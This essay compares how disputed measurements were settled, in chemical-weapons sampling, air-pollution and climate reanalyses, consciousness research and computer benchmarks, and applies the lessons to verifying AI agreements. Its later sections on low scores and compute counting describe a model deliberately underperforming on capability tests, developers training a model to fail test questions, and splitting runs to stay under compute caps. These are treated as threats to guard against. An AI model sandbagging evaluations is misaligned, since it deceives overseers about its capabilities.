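The Syrian government then supplied samples, which it said a volunteer had collected in the town. Its Scientific Studies and Research Centre had already found sarin in two soil samples from the crater, and the OPCW's laboratory found sarin in portions of both. *Syria agrees that Sarin was used in Khan Sheikhoun* (2017) noted that the government's laboratory had also found hexamine, which Syria used in making its own sarin. Two parties with opposed interests had tested the same material and got much the same result, which is the aim of an assay exchange.

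Syria rejected the report anyway. Its foreign ministry said the conclusions rested on falsifications by armed groups and Western intelligence (TASS's *Syria dismisses OPCW report on chemical weapons in Khan Shaykhun*). The deputy foreign minister, Faisal Mekdad, asked how anyone could trust inspectors who had not visited the site (TASS's *Syrian diplomat calls on OPCW experts to visit Khan Shaykhun*). Syria was objecting to the inspectors' lack of access and to the chain of custody, the record of who held each sample and when. These objections were reasonable to some extent for the opposition's samples, but they hardly explained why the government's own samples contained sarin. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, judged that the matching samples had helped dispel the doubts about custody.

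The argument became harder to settle when investigators turned to who was responsible. The Security Council had unanimously created a separate inquiry by the OPCW and the United Nations in 2015 to determine this. In autumn 2017 the inquiry blamed the Syrian government, partly because chemical markers suggested that the sarin was made with ingredients from Syria's original stockpile.

The United Nations' *Government, ‘Islamic State’ Known to Have Used Gas in Syria* records how Syria and its ally Russia responded in the Security Council. Russia objected that the inquiry had worked remotely, ignored the chain of custody and applied its mandate selectively. Both countries also disputed the chemical evidence, but only the part that pointed to a culprit, arguing that someone else could have made sarin with the same markers. The sarin finding did not rule this out, but the inquiry's case against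 Syria also depended on other evidence, such as the crater and the movements of Syrian aircraft. Kazakhstan and Ethiopia also found gaps in the case, although both wanted the inquiry to continue.

Russia vetoed an extension of the inquiry, its tenth veto in support of Syria since the war began, as the BBC's *Syria* reported. It had accepted the procedure when it helped to create the inquiry two years earlier, but it refused the result. In 2018 the OPCW's member states gave the organisation its own team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Syria was still complaining of samples from "sources with terrorist affiliations" in a statement published by the OPCW (2021).

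Syria cooperated with the OPCW's investigation team for the first time after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. The new authorities gave the team full access and documents for its investigation of another attack, at Kafr Zeita in 2016. The team examined a gas cylinder that the OPCW had kept since April 2017, and had two designated laboratories and a forensic institute further analyse 12 samples. It concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder, releasing chlorine that injured 35 named people and affected dozens more (OPCW (2026)). Better chemistry had not persuaded the old government, but because the OPCW had stored the evidence, the team could still examine it once a more willing government took over.

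### What an AI developer could put under seal

AI developers could adopt a splitting limit and an umpire without much trouble, but what the umpire would measure is less clear. A training run happens once, like the nuclear explosions of 1988, and leaves no spare sample of the computation to keep under seal. An umpire who arrives afterwards would have to rely mainly on the developer's records, and repeating the whole run would take about as much computing power as the original.

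The finished model is easier to share, because a developer could give three laboratories identical copies and avoid the sampling errors that occur in the metals trade. But each laboratory, and anyone who stole from it, would then have the entire product, whereas a metals laboratory receives only a bag of concentrate worth very little compared with the shipment. The laboratories' scores could still differ, because testers elicit a model's capabilities in different ways.

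The OPCW's controls may be more useful here than its split samples. An independent group could train a model to have a hidden ability, mix it with ordinary models, and ask evaluators to find it. Evaluators who missed it would lose the right to test real models until they passed a new test.

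## Scientific disputes given to teams that both sides had reason to trust

An umpire laboratory in the metals trade tests a sealed sample by a standard method, but scientists in a dispute often disagree about which data to use, how to analyse them and what a given result would mean. In disputes about air pollution, the temperature record and consciousness, researchers set up teams that neither side could easily dismiss. The losing sides reacted in very different ways.

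### An institute that regulators and engine makers both fund

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American nonprofit, has studied the health effects of vehicle pollution since 1980. It typically gets half its money from the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates that pollution, and half from companies that make or sell vehicles and engines in the United States. There were 28 such companies when HEI published its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000). An independent board governs the institute, which sets its own research priorities and reaches its own conclusions. The shared funding and independent board make it hard for car makers to dismiss a finding as bought by the regulator, or for environmental groups to dismiss one as bought by the industry.

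In 1997 the EPA set its first limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and lodge deep in the lungs, relying partly on two studies. In the Harvard Six Cities Study, Douglas Dockery and his colleagues followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Arden Pope and his colleagues then used American Cancer Society (ACS) records on 552,138 people in 154 cities and found that the corresponding difference was 17 percent.

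Industry spokesmen expected the new limits to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while the EPA estimated $6 billion to $8 billion, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012). Industry groups demanded the raw Six Cities data to check the analysis themselves. Harvard refused because its researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. James Ware, then the school's acting dean, later gave a second reason, that hostile analysts would have searched the data for anything they could use in an attack.

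When Dockery went to testify in Congress, protesters in white lab coats met him with signs telling Harvard to release the data. They worked for Citizens for a Sound Economy, and Dockery says the Koch brothers, owners of a large oil and chemicals business, had funded the group (Living on Earth's *Air Pollution Pioneers* (2025)). Their demand was reasonable in one respect, since outsiders should be able to check the basis of such an expensive rule. But Harvard could not simply break its promise to thousands of participants.

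In April 1997 Ware asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis, and the ACS later asked it to include Pope's study. HEI went about it as follows:

1. **Oversight.** In June 1997 HEI's board appointed an expert panel of nine. It ruled out anyone who had worked on the two studies, but not people who had criticised them. Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, who had both published doubts about the evidence, joined the panel.
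2. **Advice from interested parties.** A separate advisory board commented on the plans. Its members came from Mobil, General Motors, the EPA, the American Lung Association and the car workers' union, among others.
3. **Choosing the analysts.** Thirteen teams applied. The panel checked for ties to Harvard, for research meant to support a position on the new limits, and for authorship of the EPA's own scientific review. It chose a team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.
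4. **Access to the data.** In March 1998 all the parties signed a memorandum. Harvard and the ACS kept ownership of their data, and Krewski's team had to work in a secure computing facility and return or dispose of its copies afterwards. The original scientists could publish comments on the results but took no part in the analysis.
5. **Publishing the plan.** HEI presented the plan of analysis for public comment in April 1998.
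6. **Review.** A new panel reviewed the finished work and published its criticisms in the same volume.

Dockery, Pope and their colleagues later wrote that they had entered the project with "considerable trepidation". They had agreed to it without knowing who the analysts would be or how far the reanalysis would go.

### What the reanalysis confirmed, and who accepted it

A team of auditors first compared random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study with the computer files. They found real mistakes. A programming error had removed about 1 percent of the follow-up time from the Six Cities data. Another had left out 5,421 deaths of women in the ACS data, nearly a tenth of all the deaths. Correcting these errors made little difference, and with the original methods Krewski's team got almost the original answers:

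| Study | Gap in fine particles between cleanest and dirtiest city | Original relative risk | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| ACS | 24.5 micrograms per cubic metre | 1.17 | 1.18 |

A relative risk of 1.26 means a death rate 26 percent higher. Because the gaps in pollution differ, the two studies are easier to compare at the same increase. If the risk r applies to a gap of g micrograms, the risk for 10 micrograms is r^(10/g). The reanalysed figures then imply a death rate about 14 percent higher in the Six Cities Study and about 7 percent higher in the ACS study. Both teams had calculated correctly, but the size of the effect was still uncertain.

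Krewski's team then changed the assumptions, and some of the results weakened. When it allowed for the fall in particle levels during the Six Cities Study, the relative risk in its model dropped from 1.31 to 1.16. Adding sulphur dioxide, another pollutant from burning fuel, to the analysis of the ACS data reduced the link between particles and deaths. In some models that also allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities, the link was no longer statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. The reviewers agreed with Krewski's team that more than one component of the pollution might be responsible for the deaths.

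The original scientists welcomed the reanalysis, although they disputed some of the added variables. They had little reason to reject it, since it largely confirmed their work. The American Lung Association said it vindicated the EPA and should silence the critics. Glenn Keller, president of the Engine Manufacturers Association, had not read the study but granted that "certainly there is some connection", as Truckinginfo reported. He wanted to know whether particles were harmful below some minimum level.

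Other opponents conceded nothing. *The Ongoing Clean Air Debate*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, maintained that newer research had "only reinforced the original doubts" about the rule. During a later EPA review, trade groups again demanded the raw data (California Healthline's *EPA Study Review Links Soot to Early Deaths*). Even John Graham, a risk analyst who applauded Harvard's decision to go to HEI, was still asking for public access in 2012. In 2018, after another team had used Medicare records to link particles to deaths, EPA head Scott Pruitt revived the charge of "secret science" (Harvard Magazine, 2018).

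The opponents' resistance is not surprising, because they had never agreed to settle for a reanalysis by somebody else. They had asked to see the data themselves, and HEI's procedure was designed to keep it confidential. President Clinton had also approved the limits in 1997, before Krewski's team started work, so the reanalysis could influence only later decisions. It did make it much harder to accuse Harvard of hiding bad data or miscalculating.

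HEI also published results that hurt the EPA's case. In 2002 it reported that an error in another study it had sponsored had doubled the estimated effect of particles on deaths from heart attacks and respiratory failure. The corrected increase was 0.2 percent for each additional 10 micrograms of particles, instead of 0.4 percent (Los Angeles Times, 2002). Announcing this correction is probably better evidence of HEI's independence than the division of its budget.

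### Berkeley Earth and a promise to accept any result

Koch money also helped to pay for a new measurement of global warming. Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had criticised earlier climate research and thought that sceptics had raised fair questions about the temperature record on land. The sceptics suspected that the main research groups had selected stations with large temperature increases, that growing cities had raised the readings, and that many stations were badly placed, for example next to air-conditioning vents. Berkeley Earth began work on the new measurement in 2010 to address these concerns.

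The project had received more than $600,000 by the time it published its first results, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that criticised it. Some of the money came from a charitable foundation of Charles Koch, whose family had also funded groups that opposed climate policy. Muller's team included Saul Perlmutter, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Judith Curry, a climatologist who took many of the sceptics' criticisms seriously.

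Muller told Congress that earlier groups had used between 4,500 and 8,500 of the world's roughly 39,000 stations. His team developed a method that could use all of them, including those with short or interrupted records. When a station moves or gets a new thermometer, its readings can jump. Berkeley Earth's software cut the record at such a jump and treated the two pieces as separate stations, a technique the team called the scalpel. The researchers therefore didn't have to estimate a correction for each jump, and critics couldn't accuse them of manipulating those corrections.

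Anthony Watts, a former television weather presenter, ran a popular sceptical blog and had long argued that badly placed stations exaggerated the warming. He visited the team and helped it choose stations, according to Carbon Brief. He thought the method was promising, and on March 6, 2011 he promised on his blog to accept any result the team reached, "even if it proves my premise wrong" (Skeptical Science's *Watts, Surface Stations and BEST*). At the end of that month Muller gave Congress early results that resembled the existing records, and Watts turned against the project.

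On October 20 the team posted four papers online with its data and code. It found that land temperatures had risen by about 1°C since the 1950s (Morello (2011), in *Koch-backed research effort finds Earth is warming*). Climate scientists writing for RealClimate (2011) saw no discernible difference from earlier records and considered the finding obvious. Rural stations had warmed at least as much as urban ones (Skeptical Science). The team also found no statistically significant difference in trend between well-placed and badly placed stations, the point on which Watts had put his premise to the test.

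Watts rejected the work, and some of his reasons deserve to be taken seriously. *Climate Wattage* (Kloor, 2011) reproduces a headline in which he complained that the team had put "PR before peer review". The papers were at an early stage of review, and referees might still have found mistakes. Someone who promises to accept a result can reasonably mean a finished one. Watts also objected that the team had compared good and bad stations over 60 years, even though his ratings of their sites described only recent conditions.

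Muller answered the complaint about peer review by saying that physicists had always circulated drafts because this brought in more reviewers than a journal would. The data and code were public, so anyone could check the papers. Watts also weakened his own complaint in July 2012, when he and his colleagues released an unpublished paper and cited Muller's practice as their precedent (quoted in Borepatch 2012, a sympathetic blog).

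Watts also said that nobody had disputed that the Earth was warmer than 100 to 150 years ago, and that sceptics questioned only the amount and the causes (Freethought Blogs' *Anthony Watts struggles with climate change facts* (2011), a hostile source). He had taken this position before the results came out, when he wrote that the issue was "magnitude, uncertainties, and cause" and that the project would help with the first two (Grist). The October papers did not settle the cause, but they measured the magnitude, and their result agreed with the records he had attacked.

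Watts's promise failed partly because it did not specify whether a draft counted as a result, which figure would prove his premise wrong, or what he would do in that case. Suppose he and Muller had agreed in writing to compare the stations over the last 30 years. Under the agreement, Watts would withdraw his claim if a journal accepted a paper showing that badly placed stations had warmed by less than 0.05°C per decade more than well-placed ones. He might still have broken that promise, but he could not have objected to the timing or the period.

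### Registering predictions before the data

Researchers call this kind of advance commitment preregistration. They deposit a dated document before analysing the data, stating what they will measure, how they will analyse it and which results would count against them. This stops them from trying many analyses and keeping the one they like. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. An AI developer could similarly pick a favourable result if it were able to run 20 versions of a capability evaluation and choose which one to report.

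In an adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, scientists who disagree design a test together. The Cogitate Consortium combined this approach with preregistration to test two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central role. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the theory's supporters think this network is mainly at the back of the brain.

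*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out a protocol signed by the leading theorists of both camps, including Stanislas Dehaene for the workspace theory and Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch for integrated information theory. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the work. Researchers who supported neither theory collected and analysed the data without the theorists' involvement.

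*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 of them and with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. At least two laboratories used each technique. For the two techniques that needed no surgery, the researchers refined their analysis on a third of the data and then tested the predictions on the rest.

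| Question | Workspace theory's prediction | Integrated information theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person sees? | In the prefrontal cortex | Best at the back of the brain, with nothing gained by adding the prefrontal cortex | The type of image in both places, but the direction it faced mostly at the back |
| How does the activity change over time? | Short bursts in the prefrontal cortex when the image appears and disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the image lasts | Lasting activity at the back for the type of image, but no burst in front when it disappeared |
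| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex and visual areas, briefly | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The measure chosen in advance supported neither theory |

The missing burst was the most serious problem for the workspace theory. Weak equipment is an unlikely explanation, because the same recordings picked up strong bursts in the prefrontal cortex when the image appeared. The most serious problem for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. Sparse electrode coverage could more plausibly explain this result, since only 12 of the patients' electrodes were in the early visual areas relevant to this prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

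After the planned measure of synchrony supported neither theory, the researchers tried a different measure, which agreed with the workspace theory's prediction in the electrode data. Because they had preregistered their plan, they had to label this second analysis exploratory. Without preregistration, they could have presented it as the main result, and readers would not have known that the planned measure had failed.

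### The argument over what Cogitate had shown

The theorists had agreed in advance on how to interpret the possible outcomes, but they still disagreed about the theories afterward. Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict and let each camp publish its own interpretation with the paper. They had also acknowledged that a theorist could respond to an unfavorable result by changing the claims the experiment tested, which were about where in the brain consciousness arises, and keeping the mathematical or computational core of the theory.

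The debate had already become bitter. In 2023, after the consortium presented its first results, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. PsyPost described that year as a particularly low point. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper on measurement gaps across theories of consciousness, notes that workspace theorists have also published their own reading of the data. It takes a gloomy view of the whole exercise, noting that neither theory's central prediction survived intact when somebody finally tested them, after thirty years of complaints that nobody tested theories of consciousness.

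Koch, one of the participants, had bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine in 1998 that scientists would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. He conceded in 2023 and gave Chalmers the wine. Nautilus reports that Cogitate's results supported the concession. The two men had agreed on a deadline and a stake, which made it easy to see who had lost. But the stake was small, and Koch could concede without giving up integrated information theory.

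The theorists have not abandoned the method. Koch, Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache co-wrote a new plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026). They evidently did not conclude from the disappointing results that the neutral researchers had treated them unfairly.

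### What each side had committed to

| Party | Commitment before the result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard and ACS scientists | To give their data to analysts they could not choose | Accepted a result that largely favoured them |
| Industry opponents of the EPA's limits | None, although vehicle and engine makers paid half of HEI's usual budget | Some conceded a link, others kept fighting |
| Anthony Watts | To accept any result, without defining one | Rejected the result |
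| Consciousness theorists | To specific predictions and criteria for failure | Kept their theories but agreed to another test |

The theorists made the most precise commitment, which made their failures public in a way that Watts could avoid. Failure was also easier for them to accept, because they stood to lose some reputation but no money, and both camps had something to be unhappy about. An AI developer that has to cancel a product because of a measurement would have a much stronger reason to dispute it.

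Cogitate's criteria also left a gap that such a developer could exploit. The theorists had agreed on which predictions mattered most, but not on a formula for combining results from different brain-recording techniques. Ferrante and colleagues wrote that the field urgently needed one. Suppose two AI companies agree on five capability evaluations and a threshold for each, and one company's model exceeds the threshold on two of them. Unless the companies have already decided whether two is enough, they will have to negotiate that after both know whose model it affects.

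## Performance tests that competing computer makers run under common rules

Unlike the consciousness theorists, who had only their reputations at stake, computer makers lose sales when a competitor's machine scores higher. Yet since 1988 many of them have published their scores under rules they wrote together. They started because nobody believed the figures they had been publishing separately.

### Database speed claims in the 1980s

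In the early 1980s, banks and shops began to process each withdrawal or sale on a computer as it happened. Companies competed hard to sell them the systems, and from the middle of the decade they advertised speeds on TP1, a test that originated at IBM. TP1 imitated cash-machine transactions but left out the network and the people at the terminals, so a system could run much faster on the test than it would in a bank. Nobody supervised the testing. Shanley recalls in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (1998) that customers and the press put little trust in the claims, and that companies felt their competitors' inflated figures were ruining everyone's credibility.

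In 1985 the database researcher Jim Gray published a stricter test, DebitCredit. It covered the whole system and required 95 percent of transactions to finish within a second and the company to state the system's full price, including five years of maintenance. Companies adopted the test and then dropped the requirements that hurt their scores. In August 1988 the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which would own the tests and enforce the rules. Shanley later ran the TPC, so his history is an insider's account, but he is frank about the council's failures.

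The council based its first test, TPC-A, on DebitCredit. The score was the number of simple bank transactions a system completed per second while at least 90 percent of them took less than two seconds. For each transaction per second, the company had to simulate ten terminals and include their cost in the price. The first result, published in July 1990, was 33 transactions per second at $25,500 per transaction per second, which implies 330 simulated terminals and a total price of about $840,000.

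The members disagreed about whether the test should include terminals and networks. Companies that sold only servers or database software wanted them left out, and their opponents warned that omitting them would produce artificially high speeds and low prices. In 1990 the council published a second test, TPC-B, without terminals and networks, so each camp had a test it considered fair. TPC-A attracted about 300 results and TPC-B about 130.

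### Disclosure, audits and challenges

The council added most of its enforcement after companies had started to complain about each other's results. By the end of 1993 a company had to go through these steps:

1. **Common specification.** The company runs the test as the council's document describes it. It can use any hardware and software that does the required work.
2. **Independent audit.** An auditor certified by the council checks the test before the company announces anything. The company pays for this.
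3. **Full disclosure.** The company publishes a report on how it set up and ran the test, which lets competitors look for mistakes and tricks.
4. **Review and challenge.** According to the trade publication Tech Monitor, council members have 60 days to review a new result. A technical board investigates challenges and makes a recommendation, and the full council votes. If it finds a serious breach, it removes the result from the official list.
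5. **Fair advertising.** Companies must quote results accurately and without misleading omissions. The council has ordered retractions and imposed fines.

Competitors make good reviewers because they understand the machines and benefit from finding a fault. But they can act only on what the company being reviewed discloses, and before the audits became compulsory they had to wait until it had publicised its result.

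Computer makers accepted the TPC-A test, but its scores overstated improvements in everyday performance. The best result rose from 33 to 3,692 transactions per second, roughly 111 times as high, and Shanley says real-world performance did not improve that much. Hardware and software got faster, but the first results also came from badly tuned systems, and companies learned from each other how to run the test well. Customers could still use the test to compare two machines.

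### Oracle's special feature

In 1992 the database company Oracle released a version of its software with a feature called discrete transactions, which sped up short, simple transactions. An online post that August, *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"* (1992), pointed out that one computer's TPC-B score had more than doubled with the new software, from 153 to 315 transactions per second. Oracle had also improved the software in other ways and changed how it stored the accounts, so the feature accounted for only part of the increase. Devine (1992) replied to Charles Levine, of the competing computer maker Tandem, that the feature probably complied with the wording of the rules but not their intent.

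The argument became a scandal in April 1993, when the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding the feature solely to inflate its TPC-A results. According to Tech Monitor, Standish said discrete transactions skipped many of the database's normal integrity checks and kept just enough to pass the test, so few if any customers could use the feature in practice. Oracle answered that it had followed the specification, which did not prohibit such features. An outside contributor to the online discussion *Re: Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article* (1993) supported Oracle, arguing that the feature met the integrity rules in full and resembled a technique IBM had introduced in 1976, long before these tests existed.

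The council never ruled on whether Oracle had cheated. In September 1993 it passed Clause 0.2, which prohibits any product or pricing whose main purpose is to improve a TPC result without a corresponding real-world use. That month and in December it also approved the compulsory audits, which it had previously only recommended. Clause 0.2 took effect for TPC-A and TPC-B in June 1994. Oracle chose not to test its feature against the clause and had withdrawn all its affected results by October, but remained a member.

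This is closer to real acceptance than anything in the nuclear experiment, because Oracle gave up results it had paid for and advertised. Oracle may not have lost much, however, since the council had approved a more demanding successor to TPC-A in 1992 and nobody had formally found Oracle at fault.

### MLPerf

Makers of AI chips now compete under a similar system called MLPerf, a family of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model on a given dataset until it reaches a fixed quality target. Without the target, a company could finish sooner by training a worse model. Training times vary by chance, so a company runs each test several times, discards the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* puts the remaining uncertainty at roughly 2.5 percent for image tests and 5 percent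 for most others.

Companies can enter a closed or an open division. In the closed division, they must use essentially the same model and training method as MLCommons' reference version, so differences in training time come mainly from the hardware and software. In the open division, they may change the model or the method as long as they reach the target.

Before MLCommons publishes a round of results, the participating companies can inspect each other's code, logs and results and raise objections. A company whose entry has a fault can correct or withdraw it. The rules for MLPerf Inference, which measures how fast systems run trained models, also provide for an audit of one randomly chosen entry and let the review committee pick a second. MLCommons keeps a public log of results that it changed or invalidated after publication.

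The advertising rules give outsiders figures they can check. In November 2026 NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced that its new Vera Rubin system did more than ten times as much work per watt as its predecessor on one test of AI agents. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) gives the figures in its small print. The new system produced 41,414 tokens (pieces of text) per second on 100.89 kilowatts, or about 410 per kilowatt. The old one produced 2,210 on 60 kilowatts, or about 37 per kilowatt, so the ratio is about 11, which matches the claim. But the comparison holds at one minimum response speed, which NVIDIA chose, and the Vera Rubin result was still awaiting verification and peer review.

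Participation is broad but selective. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) lists 20 organisations in the November 2025 training round, including NVIDIA and its competitor AMD but not Google, which designs its own AI chips. MLCommons' press release *CORRECTION* lists 24 in the June 2026 round, including Google but not Amazon, Huawei, Intel or Cerebras, which also make AI chips. In November Google (2026) published 10 results, some on its own chips and some on NVIDIA's.

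The companies also choose which tests to enter. In June AMD entered three, according to Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2026) in *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* says that only NVIDIA's platform was entered in all seven. The size of the system a company chooses can matter as much as the test. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that AMD led one test that September with a cluster of 512 chips, while the clusters of NVIDIA's established chips had 288. After an earlier round, The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* called the results only partially comparable for this reason.

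A company that expects a bad result can therefore stay away, which probably helps to explain why those that do enter accept the outcome.

### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models rather than computers, became the industry's best-known ranking without having comparable rules. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model with score A should beat one with score B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so a model with a 38-point lead should win about 55 percent of the time.

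*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that some developers tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

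Even if all the versions are equally good, the best score will be too high because the developer picks the luckiest one. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N scores will average μ + cσ, where c is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had an uncertainty of about 21 points either way, so σ was about 11, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

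Developers also gain by learning what Arena visitors ask for. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the Arena's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7 percent. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70 percent Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. They also counted 205 models that the operators had effectively retired, although the official list had only 47.

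Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models in the Arena and thought it was at a disadvantage. One of their estimates is also unreliable. They write in one place that testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 versions raises it by about 50. Both figures come from a simulation.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of the study. The operators said any developer could test privately, under a policy they had published in March 2024, and that they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. They pointed out that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and estimated the gain from 50 private tests at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in. They replied that the difference between the two identical copies' scores was within the normal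 uncertainty. That is correct, but a developer allowed to keep only the higher score still benefits from the difference.

Some of the disagreement was about definitions. LMArena objected to Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.8 percent for open models and gave its own figure of 40.9 percent. The 8.8 percent covers only fully open-source models, and Singh and colleagues' total is 38.6 percent when open-weight models are included.

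LMArena also argued that helping developers find their best version is good, and a larger gain from testing could reflect a better model. Willison thought its first response had avoided the main problem, that a developer could test dozens of versions and hide every score but the best. Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score and cap the number of private versions. LMArena promised only to state its testing policy more clearly, mark retired models, and label some scores provisional. The label would apply if the developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, and would stay until the model had 2,000 new votes.

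A chip maker can also experiment in private before it enters MLPerf. But MLPerf averages several runs, which reduces the benefit of luck, and competitors can inspect the code behind the final result. Arena developers could not inspect each other's entries this way.

### When companies want a low score

Under an agreement to limit AI, a developer would benefit from scoring low, so rules designed to catch exaggeration would often miss cheating. A high score in a properly supervised test proves that the system can perform at least that well, but a low score may only mean that the test failed to draw out the system's full ability, and a model may even underperform deliberately. Similarly, a developer that reports 10²⁶ FLOP has shown that it used at least that much compute, but not that it used no more.

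An AI agreement could reverse some of the TPC's rules. Clause 0.2 prohibits features that improve a score without helping customers. The AI version could prohibit changes that lower a score without making the model less capable in normal use, such as training it to fail the test questions or splitting one training run into two that each stay below the threshold. The TPC requires companies to test a product that customers can buy. AI inspectors would also have to test the models that a developer uses only internally, which may be its most capable.

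MLPerf's method of averaging would be dangerous for capability tests. Suppose five teams test a model against a capability threshold of 50, and it scores 40, 44, 45, 46 and 62. Discarding the highest and lowest scores and averaging the rest gives 45, which is below the threshold. But if the fifth team got 62 because it used better tools, the model has the capability and the other four teams failed to elicit it. The agreement should therefore give most weight to the highest score and have another team repeat that test to rule out luck or a mistake. The developer should also have to disclose every test, because otherwise it could run 27 tests and report only the lowest score.

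Participation could not be voluntary either, since the developer most likely to exceed a limit has the most reason to stay out.

Competitors would still want to find each other's violations, perhaps even more than they do now. But a TPC reviewer looks for something improper in a report, whereas a competitor enforcing a compute limit would often have to find a training run that the report leaves out, using outside evidence such as chip purchases or electricity use. An umpire with no model of its own would also be a safer judge of the final result than competitors would. The TPC's members vote on each other's cases, and under a limit on AI, every other member could profit from a vote that halted the leading developer, whether or not it had broken the rules.

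## How the computation used in a training run is counted

MLPerf scores a system on how long it takes to train a model, which can be timed directly. A cap on training compute depends on the number of operations, which developers have to estimate. The two usual methods give different estimates for the same model, even when everybody is honest. People who agree on the arithmetic may still disagree about which operations to count.

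### Two estimates for one model

The first method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens of training text. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more operations, for a total of six per parameter per token. For models that use only part of the network for each token, N includes only the parameters in use.

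The second method starts from the hardware:

C = n × t × H × U

The computation used in a training run can be estimated as n × t × H × U, where n is the number of chips, t is the time they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieve in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that U is typically between 20 and 60 percent for language models. Utilisation is well below 100 percent because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

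Meta's Llama 3.1 405B dates from July 2024 and is far from the frontier now, but Meta published the figures that both methods need. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first method yields

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

For the second method, Meta's model card reports 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. NVIDIA puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format Meta used. Utilisation was about 40 percent, which gives

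(1.11 × 10¹¹) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The second figure is about 16 percent higher, partly because the short formula omits most of the computation used in attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in a passage. Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵. NVIDIA's figure for a passage of 8,192 tokens implies 4.13 × 10²⁵ over the whole run.

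The rest probably comes from lost time. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, and said only that its chips spent more than 90 percent of the elapsed time on useful training. If the true share was 92 percent, the hardware estimate falls to 4.04 × 10²⁵, almost the same as the detailed count. Utilisation also varied between 38 and 43 percent across stages of the run, and this alone can change the hardware estimate from 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵.

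So a rival who trusted every number Meta published could still get a different total. Under the 10 percent tolerance that North and South agreed on in the earlier example, the Llama count would have gone to the umpire even though nobody had cheated. Llama was also a fairly easy case, since Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models.

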